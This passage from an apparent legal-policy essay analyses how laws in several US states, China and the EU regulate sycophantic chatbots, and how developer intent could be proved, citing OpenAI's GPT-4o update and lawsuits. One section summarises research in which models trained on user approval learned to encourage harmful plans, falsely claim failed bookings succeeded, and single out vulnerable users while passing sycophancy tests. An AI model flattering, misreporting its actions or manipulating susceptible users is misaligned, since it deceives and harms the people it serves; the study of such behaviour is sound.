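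Connecticut's next clause, (G), addresses engagement more directly, covering "optimizing user engagement in any manner that disregards" the other protections for minors. *SB 5 in Five*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, suggests that this may extend the law beyond the listed outputs. Of the clauses in the four state laws, (G) comes closest to regulating the design objective, and a prosecutor could use training records to prove a breach. An operator may still train a chatbot to increase the time users spend with it, provided the operator respects the other clauses, and the clause on praise already requires an intention. The wording leaves open whether a company "disregards" the praise clause when it optimises for session length and never checks for flattery.

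The words "industry standards" may weaken all of this. If operators have no shared standard for excessive praise, the state must first prove what the standard is. If the standard is low, an operator can defend itself by meeting it. Washington's "reasonable measures" wording, by contrast, lets a judge conclude that a whole industry has been careless, as judges sometimes do in negligence cases.

Both states leave "excessive" undefined. The Future of Privacy Forum raises a similar problem with other terms in Connecticut's list, including "inappropriate emotional dependence", and asks how operators should separate prohibited interactions from benign ones. In American constitutional law, a statute is void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. A purpose requirement partly addresses this problem. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. The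 Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court observed that a requirement of intent can reduce a law's vagueness, because people usually know what they are trying to do. A company that deliberately used praise to hook children would therefore struggle to argue that it had no warning.

#### China's design goals

Draft measures on human-like AI services from China's internet regulator would prohibit providers from adopting certain design goals, among them replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology and inducing dependence (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2025). Because the ban covers providers' goals, an inspector would not need to judge how much praise is too much, and would examine product plans and training targets before reading any conversations.

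Five agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to a translation by the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa Partners (2026). The draft covered services that interact emotionally with people, but the final text covers only those that do so continuously. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists safety assessments, measures against addiction and extra protection for minors and elderly users among the duties.

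Dong and Wang (2026) argue in a Chinese journal article that China's measures also define their core concepts too vaguely. They recommend a general definition followed by a list of examples, and separate duties for companies that provide a service directly and those that provide it indirectly. Separate duties would address the gap in Connecticut's rules between the operator and the supplier of its model.

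### Flattery as an output

Under New York's clause, an operator breaks the law if it provides a covered chatbot to a known minor and the chatbot's features generate flattery or sycophancy "at any point" in an interaction. The clause does not require a particular purpose, set a threshold of excess or make allowance for reasonable efforts. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, as well as damages, repayment of profits and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The law covers generative systems that give ongoing, adaptive responses in natural language, so it includes general assistants as well as products sold as companions.

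The first draft of the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), introduced in January, was narrower than the final law. It covered outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy with the user over the user's safety". A prosecutor would have had to identify a safety interest and show that the chatbot put flattery or sycophancy ahead of it. The draft would have applied if a boy said he had stopped taking his medication and the chatbot praised his independence. It would not have applied if the chatbot overpraised his drawing, though the final law might.

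The legislature restricted enforcement while it broadened the ban. The January draft let injured individuals sue and, in some cases of self-harm, presumed that the chatbot had contributed. The final text drops both provisions and leaves enforcement to the attorney general. This makes the broad wording less dangerous for operators, since one public official has to decide that a case is worth bringing. But operators must also guess how that official will use her discretion, and the vagueness doctrine is meant partly to prevent arbitrary enforcement.

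When New York's governor signed the law, Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, said that several of its categories are broadly worded or undefined. She asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Associated Press, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, ABC News, 2026). For example, a chatbot maths tutor that tells a discouraged ten-year-old "good thinking" is being responsive, but a critic could also call it flattering.

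New York has several possible replies. The attorney general may issue regulations, so she could define both terms before bringing a case. She could adopt a test of preference sensitivity, which operators could run themselves. Courts can also rely on ordinary meaning. "Flattery" usually means insincere or overdone praise, which would exclude the maths tutor. But dictionaries often define "sycophancy" as flattering someone to gain an advantage, and a defendant could use that definition to argue that the clause requires purpose, even though the legislature left it out.

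Without such regulations, the clause is the most vulnerable of the four to a vagueness challenge. Courts usually tolerate more vagueness in rules for businesses than in rules for individuals, because businesses can get legal advice, but courts demand more precision when a rule may restrict speech.

#### California's middle course

California's clause also concerns outputs and requires no proof of purpose, but it has two limits that New York's lacks. The praise must be "disproportionate to the context", so a court can compare it with what the child did. A chatbot can praise a child enthusiastically for reading her first book, but its praise should be calmer when she has spelled her name. The operator also only has to take reasonable measures, so one gushing reply does not prove a breach. A prosecutor would need to show how often the chatbot overpraises children and what the operator did about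 it.

Other parts of the Act deal with effects. Before releasing a new chatbot or substantially changing an old one, an operator must assess the risk of several harms to children and take measures that reasonably reduce them. These harms include severe psychological or emotional harm, if it is foreseeable and would affect "a reasonable child". That phrase may leave out children who are unusually easy to influence, although they are most at risk from a sycophantic chatbot. Public prosecutors can sue over violations, but a child can sue only after suffering actual harm, so a flattering chatbot might violate the Act without entitling any child to compensation.

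An earlier version of the bill would have imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of these harms. The legislature dropped that duty, along with punitive damages for injured children. Lecher reports that OpenAI supported the bill that passed. According to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless it was amended to remove "overly prescriptive and burdensome" obligations. The coalition's objection is about the cost of compliance, so making the rule more detailed to fix vagueness would strengthen it.

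### The clause on agreement that Connecticut dropped

Washington, Connecticut and California all regulate praise by chatbots, but a chatbot can also be sycophantic by agreeing with a child's false belief without complimenting her. If she asks whether her friends secretly hate her, the chatbot might say yes because she seems to expect it. A clause about excessive praise won't cover that answer, though New York's term "sycophancy" might.

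The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5 An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) describes a Connecticut bill as it stood in April. The bill would have barred operators from providing a companion chatbot to a minor if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot could put validation of the user's beliefs, preferences or desires above factual accuracy or the user's safety. A separate clause covered rewards or affirmations given at unpredictable intervals to maximise the time a child spends with the chatbot.

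A foreseeability test requires less proof than a purpose test or an output test. The state would have had to show only that the model could behave this way and that a sensible operator would have known, without producing an internal memo or even a bad conversation with a real child. Since Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy in every model they measured, an operator could hardly claim that it was unforeseeable. But nearly every chatbot would fail such a test. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) likewise argues that the prohibitions as a whole might amount to a ban on chatbots for under-18s, because developers can't reliably prevent a language model from producing particular outputs. A test of what a model could do needs a threshold, such as a maximum rate of failure on specified prompts, and the draft had none.

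DLA Piper also expected a constitutional challenge to the validation clause. It thought the references to "beliefs" and "factual accuracy" might lead to free-speech claims and accusations of political bias, depending on how the state enforced the clause. Suppose a teenager tells a chatbot that a particular war was unjust, and the chatbot agrees. To prosecute, the state would have to decide whether the belief was accurate, and the First Amendment gives officials very little power to settle such questions. The clause would be easier to defend if it covered only claims with a checkable answer, such as the dose of a medicine. A rule based on preference sensitivity would also avoid the problem, because an investigator can show that the chatbot's answer changed with the teenager's opinion without deciding whether the war was unjust.

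Connecticut's Act, as passed, contains neither the draft's validation clause nor its foreseeability test. DLA Piper's alert of 7 May presented the draft wording as enacted law, and Tobey and colleagues repeated the description in September. The enacted text replaced the test of foreseeable capability with one of intended technique, which protects operators better and makes the state's case harder to prove. New York moved in the opposite direction the same year by removing the comparison with safety from its draft.

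### Laws that accept either purpose or effect

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act covers both intent and effect. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The system must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. The prohibition protects adults and children equally. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

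The word "purposefully" appears to require intent, while "or the effect" appears to remove that requirement. The two fit together if the first describes the technique and the second its result. A company that deliberately uses a manipulative method can't defend itself by saying it never wanted anyone to make a worse decision. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 treat a system as potentially covered even if nobody chose its manipulative method. They give the example of a model that learns manipulation because manipulative answers score well in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A provider that has taken appropriate steps to prevent and reduce incidental manipulation has a better defence, so on this reading a developer's precautions matter more than its original intent.

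The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's courts can settle what Article 5(1)(a) means. Most flattery would fall outside it. A chatbot that overrates someone's novel hasn't caused significant harm unless she does something like quit her job to write, and even then a regulator would have to prove that the praise changed her decision. The Article is easier to apply to a chatbot that encourages a delusion or a ruinous purchase.

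California's privacy regulations address intent more explicitly. Under section 7004, an interface is a dark pattern if it substantially subverts or impairs a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice. The designer's intent is a factor but is not decisive. A business may be responsible for an effect it did not intend if it knows about the problem and fails to fix it. Deliberate ignorance also counts against the business, which addresses the worry that basing liability on intent rewards companies for never measuring what their products do.

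Section 7004 applies to the screens where people consent to the use of their data or exercise privacy rights, not to a chatbot's conversation. SB 1119 defines a dark pattern as a design choice with "the substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy", but forbids such patterns only in the Act's own safety features and controls. That ban would stop an operator from hiding the parental settings behind a confusing menu, but a chatbot that flatters a child into staying online would be unlawful only under some other clause. In their December 2025 letter, the attorneys general used the term more broadly than either California text does, calling sycophantic outputs dark patterns.

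### General consumer law

Adults in the United States must rely mainly on consumer protection law that long predates chatbots. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive and unfair practices, and neither requires proof of intent. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that would affect her decisions. If a company advertises a chatbot as honest and objective but it tells users what they want to hear, the company may have deceived them even if every employee believed the advertisement.

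An FTC deception claim depends on what the company told the public. A developer that promises a cheerful companion has not claimed that its chatbot is candid, so the FTC would have to argue that the developer left out something important, such as the fact that it trained the model on users' approval. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI systems with undisclosed objectives. The view that this covers engagement as an objective is a commentator's inference, and even a final policy statement would not bind a court.

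The FTC can find a practice unfair even if the company made no false claim. Sycophancy easily meets the requirement that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, since users can't guard against a bias they don't notice. Substantial injury is harder to show. The FTC said in its 1980 policy statement that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, and that it looks mostly for lost money or damage to health and safety. Legal fees might qualify if a chatbot encouraged a user to pursue a hopeless case, but a growing dependence on the chatbot's approval might not, unless it leads to harm that the FTC can measure.

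Most states have similar statutes, and their attorneys general are now using them more actively than the FTC. Washington and Connecticut made a breach of their chatbot laws an unfair or deceptive practice under state consumer law, so prosecutors who prove a breach need not prove deception separately. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under existing consumer protection laws, the Associated Press reported.

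In their letter of December 2025, the attorneys general relied on general laws of this kind. They asked 13 companies to test their models for sycophantic and delusional outputs before release, notify users who had received harmful outputs, and admit independent auditors who could publish their findings without the company's approval. The companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit to these measures. The letter created no new legal duty, but it may matter as evidence. A developer warned by dozens of attorneys general would find it difficult to claim that it did not know its model might flatter people, and what it knew matters under any rule that covers knowing acceptance.

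### Is design easier to regulate than speech?

American courts are most suspicious of laws that require officials to read a message to decide whether it is legal. The government then usually has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. New York's clause seems to belong in this category, because nobody can identify flattery without reading it. The statute calls the forbidden behaviours "design features", but it defines most of them by the outputs they generate, so the label alone is unlikely to satisfy a court.

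New York would first argue that a chatbot's output isn't protected speech because no human composed it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to hold that such output was protected. The question remains unsettled, and users have a right to receive information whether or not the output itself is protected. New York could also argue that it is protecting children, which is a compelling interest. But in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors despite that interest, and rejected the idea that a state has a free-floating power to control what ideas children encounter.

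Washington's clause includes a purpose and seems directed at a commercial tactic, which may make it more acceptable to a court. But an official still has to read the praise and decide that it is excessive before asking what it was for.

Some of California's rules can be applied without reading what the chatbot says. Unless a parent changes the settings, SB 1119 turns off memory across conversations and push notifications for children, and limits them to one hour per session and two hours per day. New York restricts the use of personal information that a user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier. These rules may reduce sycophancy without mentioning it, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agree inappropriately more often when a matching user profile precedes the question. A chatbot that remembers less about a child has less information to base its agreement on, but it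 will also be a worse tutor.

Design rules can also be challenged in court. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that one court has blocked a Virginia rule comparable to Connecticut's default limit of one hour a day on personalised social media feeds, and that another has blocked Colorado's social media warnings. In September 2025 a federal appeals court left in place most of a Californian law on personalised feeds for minors, but blocked a requirement to hide the number of likes on a post because it singled out particular content. NetChoice, the trade association that brought that case, sued New York on 13 November 2026 over compulsory warnings on social media. Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, presents the warnings as the state forcing websites to deliver its message. The suit shows that the industry is ready to litigate over how New York protects children online, though it does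 not concern the chatbot law.

A design rule about training would probably have the best prospects. A legislature could forbid developers to use session length or return visits as a reward signal for models that children use. The rule would apply equally to chatbots that flatter and chatbots that argue, and nobody would have to judge a conversation to enforce it. Developers would still object that they decide through training what their models will express, much as an editor decides what to print. The Supreme Court gave that argument some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), when it treated the curation of social media feeds as expressive, but it expressly left open whether the same is true of algorithms that respond only to users' behaviour. Rewarding a model for time spent seems closer to using such an algorithm than to editing.

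None of the four states has enacted this rule. Connecticut's clause (G) comes closest, but it depends on a list of forbidden outputs. A ban limited to engagement would also not have covered the new reward in the GPT-4o update, which was based on users' approval, not the time they spent.

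## Judging a developer by its training intent

To apply a ban on praise "designed to" prolong use, a court has to decide what the developer intended. In disputes over sycophancy, people who accuse a developer of bad intent may mean any of these things:

- The developer wished to flatter. It wanted a chatbot that tells people what they like to hear, perhaps because flattered users keep paying.
- The reward paid for flattery. Flattering answers scored higher in training, or flattering versions scored higher when the developer chose which one to release, whatever anyone at the company wanted.
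- The developer knew that flattery would result, or knew of a serious risk, and went ahead.
- The developer failed to foresee flattery that a careful company would have expected.

Strictly speaking, training intent covers only what the developer wanted and knew. A reward that favors flattery is a design objective, which an engineer can check from the scoring system without asking what anyone was thinking. Failure to foresee flattery is negligence, which doesn't require any intent.

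Knowledge comes in degrees. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for many American criminal statutes, people act knowingly when they are practically certain of a result, and recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it. Developers are rarely certain how a training run will turn out, so requiring certainty would excuse almost all of them, and recklessness is a better standard. For the GPT-4o update, the question would be whether the testers' unease alerted OpenAI to a specific enough risk that releasing the update meant consciously disregarding it.

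Any goal that a model acquires in training is separate from its developer's intent. Training could produce a model that schemes for approval when the developer wanted candour, or a blunt model when the developer wanted flattery. Technical audits can look for such hidden objectives, but a regulator that found one would still have to ask whether anyone at the company had wanted it or known about it.

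### Five hard cases

The table applies each meaning to a hypothetical developer.

| Case | Wish to flatter | Reward for flattery | Knowledge | Failure to foresee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up ratings in the reward | No | If these users prefer flattery | If tests or complaints revealed it | Likely |
| Return visits decide which version ships | No | In selection, not in training | If someone found out why users return | Likely |
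| Training on another company's flattering answers | No | Yes, because imitation scores well | If the developer tested its model | Likely |
| Companion app made warm at users' request | For warmth only | If agreeable answers score higher | If warmth visibly brought agreement | Possible |
| Engagement reward, no sycophancy | Possibly | No | No | No flattery to foresee |

A reward based on thumbs-up ratings encourages flattery only if the raters prefer it, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found large differences between groups of raters. An investigator therefore needs the ratings as well as the description of the reward to tell whether a developer trained its model to flatter. If flattering answers did get more thumbs-up ratings, the developer's good intentions affect how much blame it deserves but not what it trained the model to do.

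Retention can shape a model without ever entering the reward. Suppose a developer trains five candidate versions for accuracy alone and releases whichever brings the most people back. Suppose also that the candidates' rates of flattery vary with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and that flattery and retention have a correlation of 0.5. The best of five normally distributed candidates lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so each release adds about

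1.16 × 0.5 × 4 = 2.3 percentage points

of flattery. If every release builds on the last winner, six releases add about 14 points. A law against using retention as a training reward would miss this entirely. The developer's engineers could truthfully testify that they had never trained the model to keep anyone talking.

Intent is even harder to judge when a developer copies another company's model. The developer may train a small model to resemble a larger one by using the larger model's answers, which is cheaper than collecting human ratings. If the larger model flatters users, the copy probably will too. An inquiry would find no intent to flatter on the copier's part, and any revealing records would be at the other company, which never intended to affect the copier's users. Judging the copier by what it knew is more useful here, because it could find out whether its model flatters with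 one inexpensive test.

Companion apps raise the question of whether users can consent to being flattered. OpenAI faced this question in 2020, when the companion app Replika was using its technology. A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that some employees thought this use too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The companies eventually stopped working together. A user who asks for a friendly companion hasn't asked it to endorse her false beliefs, so an intent test has to specify whether the developer intended warmth or agreement. If the developer wanted warmth and later saw that warmth made the model agree with delusions, it knew about the agreement from then on.

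In the last case, a developer rewards engagement and the model learns to ask good questions. The developer wanted users to return, as most businesses do, and produced no sycophancy. A rule could still forbid the reward as a precaution, just as speed limits apply to drivers who cause no accidents. Such a rule would target engagement rather than sycophancy, and its supporters would need evidence that engagement rewards are dangerous often enough to justify banning the harmless ones.

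### What models learn from users' ratings

Whether a developer should have foreseen flattery depends on what researchers knew at the time. Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* what could happen when a developer trains a model on its users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models. They gave a thumbs-up to conversations that were received especially well and a thumbs-down to those received especially badly. They then trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, and repeated the cycle with the updated model.

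Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style conversations, simulated users wanted to do something destructive, such as stealing or abusing drugs, and rated the chatbot well if it supported them, so it learned to encourage them. It also learned to tell users that it had booked their tickets when the booking tool had failed, because admitting the error brought bad ratings. In political conversations it came to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme.

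The researchers then made as few as 2% of the therapy users susceptible. The model still learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful plans, while answering everyone else appropriately. The descriptions made susceptible users easy to spot by portraying them as gullible or dependent, but the result held without that hint.

This experiment makes it harder to infer intent from outcomes. The reward was approval, and it included no instruction to look for vulnerable people. A developer might not have noticed the problem either, because the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on standard sycophancy tests as it had before training, and an average over all users would mostly reflect the 98% who got good answers. A company could see these results and honestly believe that its model was fine.

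Precautions didn't reliably help either. When Williams and colleagues made safety examples up to 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour barely declined, although the model did better on safety tests. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. That often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about tickets and began to talk users out of their trips, which is harder to detect. Adding safeguards is evidence of a developer's good faith, but it doesn't show that the safeguards worked.

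When the researchers let the model reason on a hidden scratchpad, it nearly always justified its manipulation as good for the user. They were cautious about inferring intent from this, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Even if the reasoning were accurate, it would be evidence about the model, not its developer.

Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. However, they ran no experiments with real users, and they admit that one of their four settings was unrealistic. Later evidence supports the mechanism in a milder form. The GPT-4o update added a reward based on real users' ratings, and the flattery that followed was obvious to the public, unlike the targeted manipulation in the simulation. The 2026 results from Shapira and colleagues on reward models, and from Bhattacharjee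 and colleagues on user profiles, also fit this mechanism, though neither study tested whether ratings from real people teach a model to single out vulnerable users. Still, this evidence makes it difficult for a developer in 2026 to say that flattery from a thumbs-up reward was unforeseeable.

### The argument for an intent test

A developer's control over its model supports a duty to monitor at least as well as it supports a test of intent. Supporters of an intent test can argue that a developer chooses its data, its rewards and its release date, but not each answer that hundreds of millions of people receive. It seems fair to judge a company on its own decisions, but it keeps making them after release. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions within days and then replaced the model. A company that can measure flattery and withdraw a flattering model also controls how long the effect lasts.

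The argument from blame is that a company exploits customers' judgement if it flatters them to keep their subscriptions, but is at worst careless if it flatters them by accident. Most people would want courts to treat the two differently, at least when deciding punishment. But judging intent requires deciding whose state of mind counts as the company's. In the same launch, an engineer may want high ratings, a product manager may want return visits and a policy researcher may want candour. In California, an employer owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct, approved it or consciously disregarded the danger. This rule protects companies from punishment for one bad employee's actions, but it also protects executives who never hear what their engineers know.

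The argument from advance notice in discrimination law also applies here, since a developer knows before a launch whether it is trying to flatter people. However, an intent test gives such clear notice only if it is limited to what the developer wanted. If the law also covers what a developer recklessly accepted or should have foreseen, the developer has to predict how a jury will later judge its caution. A rule that set a maximum preference sensitivity on a published set of prompts would arguably give better notice than any intent test, because an engineer could run the prompts and check the result.

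Finally, developers need freedom to experiment. Nobody knows in advance which combination of warmth, memory and feedback makes a useful assistant, and a company liable for every bad result might never try anything unusual. The public is better informed because Williams and colleagues deliberately trained manipulative models, but they did so with simulated people. A developer that releases an untested personality to millions of customers is also running an experiment, and most of those customers don't know they are part of it. A legislature could exempt laboratory work and small trials from liability without making intent the test for products in general use.

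Blame is the hardest of these considerations to account for when judging sycophancy by its effects. A court can use a measured effect to decide what to correct, but not to determine whether the company caused it knowingly or through bad luck.

### Records that could prove intent

A developer's files contain close equivalents of the evidence that courts use under *Arlington Heights*. The reward specification lists each signal in the training reward and its weight. If session length has a positive weight, the developer rewarded engagement, whatever its executives say about their motives. To establish that it also rewarded flattery, an investigator would have to run the scoring system on pairs of answers, one flattering and one candid, and see which scored higher.

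If a company's launch criteria let a fall in daily users stop a release but not a rise in sycophancy, the company has decided that usage matters more, even if nobody said so. A/B test dashboards can be stronger evidence of intent, because they record what the decision-makers saw. If a dashboard showed that version B flattered users more than version A and also kept more of them coming back, and the company chose B, it at least knew about the flattery. If the dashboard didn't measure sycophancy, the same choice might show only that the company didn't check for it.

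Internal messages are usually the best evidence of what a developer knew and the only likely evidence of what it wanted. They are easy to misread, since an engineer who writes "users love it when it agrees with them" may be reporting a problem or proposing a strategy. Whistleblowers can supply the context and tell investigators which documents to request. Georgetown Law's list of questions includes whether executives' pay depends on user growth or daily messages, who approved each release, and what the company did with its testers' reports. A bonus for daily messages would give an executive a reason to overlook flattery, though it wouldn't prove that anyone wanted it.

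### How OpenAI chose the April 2025 update

The fullest public account of such a decision comes from the journalists Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. They report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure. Engineers had built many versions of the GPT-4o update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

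The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what the company calls a "vibe check". One member said the team found that it "felt off". It was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. In the reporters' words, "performance metrics won out over vibes", and OpenAI released HH on 25 April.

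OpenAI described the sycophantic effects as unintended and reported no usage figures, but the employees say that HH also did better on return visits. That makes the release resemble the case of the hypothetical developer that chooses its model by retention, although HH's training had also favoured approval. OpenAI also wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The Slack channel is hard to reconcile with that, unless the team's discussions happened outside the formal tests or after them. Dated messages from the channel would probably settle the matter.

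The account doesn't show that OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to flatter users. None of the employees it quotes said that managers knew flattery was bringing people back or chose HH for that reason. Hannah Wong, a spokeswoman, said OpenAI pays attention to whether users return because it "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is a reasonable motive, but the return rate would also rise if a model had made people dependent.

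OpenAI's next step is better evidence of knowledge than the launch itself. It replaced HH with GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had just written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI kept GG as the default because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. If that is right, the company knowingly accepted some sycophancy, rather than merely risking it, for the sake of a better model. Under *Feeney*, that would be acting "in spite of" the effect.

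The investigation also bears on what OpenAI should have foreseen. Its competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022, but OpenAI was still developing its own when it released HH. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, said some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A prosecutor could use that memo to prove that OpenAI wanted more engagement, but she would need other evidence to prove that it meant to get it through flattery. This evidence also comes from press reports that rely partly on unnamed sources, and nobody has tested it by cross-examination.

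### What the lawsuits against OpenAI allege

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death. They say OpenAI's systems detected how serious Adam's conversations were but prioritized engagement and session length over his safety (Fortune, 2025). Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, said the case would be about whether OpenAI had rushed a dangerous product to market to win the AI race.

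OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in its answer that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. The HH launch can't have caused his death, because he died two weeks before it. Records of that launch might still show how OpenAI weighed usage against safety, but the Raines would need evidence about earlier versions to connect any such choice to their son's death.

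The Raines' claims remain unproved. Their case is in San Francisco Superior Court, where Judge Ethan Schulman is overseeing 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If it wins that argument, the families lose their strict product liability claims, which require them to prove a defect but not carelessness, and will have to rely on negligence. What OpenAI knew or ought to have known would then matter much more. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), published on 1 December, treats the company's responsibility as an open question.

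The latest family to join alleges that ChatGPT made "dark philosophical statements" designed to deepen their 15-year-old son's engagement. His father counted the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" 32 times in three sessions. This repetition might help show how the conversations affected the boy, but the family would need OpenAI's records to show that the company designed the chatbot to talk that way.

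In *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, the suit over Graciela Dela Torre's attempt to reopen her disability settlement, the insurer alleges intent more directly, claiming that OpenAI programmed ChatGPT to keep users talking. Its claim of unauthorised legal practice may not depend on this allegation. Stanford Law School's commentary points out that drafting the court papers would have been unauthorised practice in Illinois "with or without the flattery". Nippon was still asking the court to forbid OpenAI to practise law in the state when the commentary appeared in the second half of 2026. The commentary concludes that ChatGPT did what it did "by design", but its evidence is a conversation and a complaint, and neither can establish OpenAI's purpose.

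State governments are making similar claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyses the complaints that eight attorneys general filed separately on 14 October, with the same outside lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI promised safety it didn't deliver. They also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users and make them dependent. That inference is weak on its own, because Williams and colleagues produced extreme sycophancy by rewarding approval alone. The states also rely on whistleblowers, who say OpenAI should have known about the dangers and failed to deal with them. If true, those accounts are better evidence of knowledge or negligence than of a plan to manipulate.

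In April 2026 a federal judge let the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself continue its suit against OpenAI, despite a parallel case in state court. Law360's case-tracking page, *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025), reports that the judge doubted the state case would resolve the federal one. His decision was procedural, and he made no finding about whether ChatGPT was to blame.

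### What the social-media juries decided

Juries have reached verdicts on engagement-driven design in social media cases. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., who had used YouTube from the age of six and Instagram from 11. She said their features had hooked her and contributed to her depression. Her lawyers focused on infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters, because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

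Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) quotes a document that jurors saw from Meta, which owns Instagram: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". According to another memo they saw, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that keeping young users safe had always been a priority. The companies blamed abuse at home for the woman's difficulties and noted that her therapist had never recorded social media as a cause.

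The documents were evidence of motive, but the jury didn't have to find a motive to hold the companies liable. On the Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, the jury found that the company was negligent in its design or operation, that this negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, and that YouTube knew or should "reasonably have known" that the design was likely to be dangerous to minors. The last finding covers both knowledge and failure to foresee, so it doesn't show which the jurors believed. Daily Journal reports that they split 10 to 2 on negligence.

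To award punitive damages, the jury also had to decide, on a separate *Verdict Form* on damages, whether K.G.M. had proved "malice, oppression, or fraud" by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual balance of probabilities. The jury found that K.G.M. had proved this against both companies and added $3 million in punitive damages to $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70%. Under California law, malice includes willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety, so a company can act with malice without wanting to hurt anyone. Internal documents are most useful on this question because they can show that managers knew of a danger. The forms don't record which documents persuaded the jury.

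The Lanier Law Firm's *Court Denies Motion to Overturn $6 Million Verdict*, from K.G.M.'s lawyers, describes the verdict in stronger terms, as a finding that the companies deliberately designed addictive platforms and acted with "malice, oppression, and fraud". But the jurors answered a question about negligent design, and the damages form listed malice, oppression and fraud as alternatives.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict, finding ample evidence for it and for the punitive damages, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026). Meta has appealed, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* (2026) reported in November that Meta, Alphabet, TikTok and finally Snap had settled another case.

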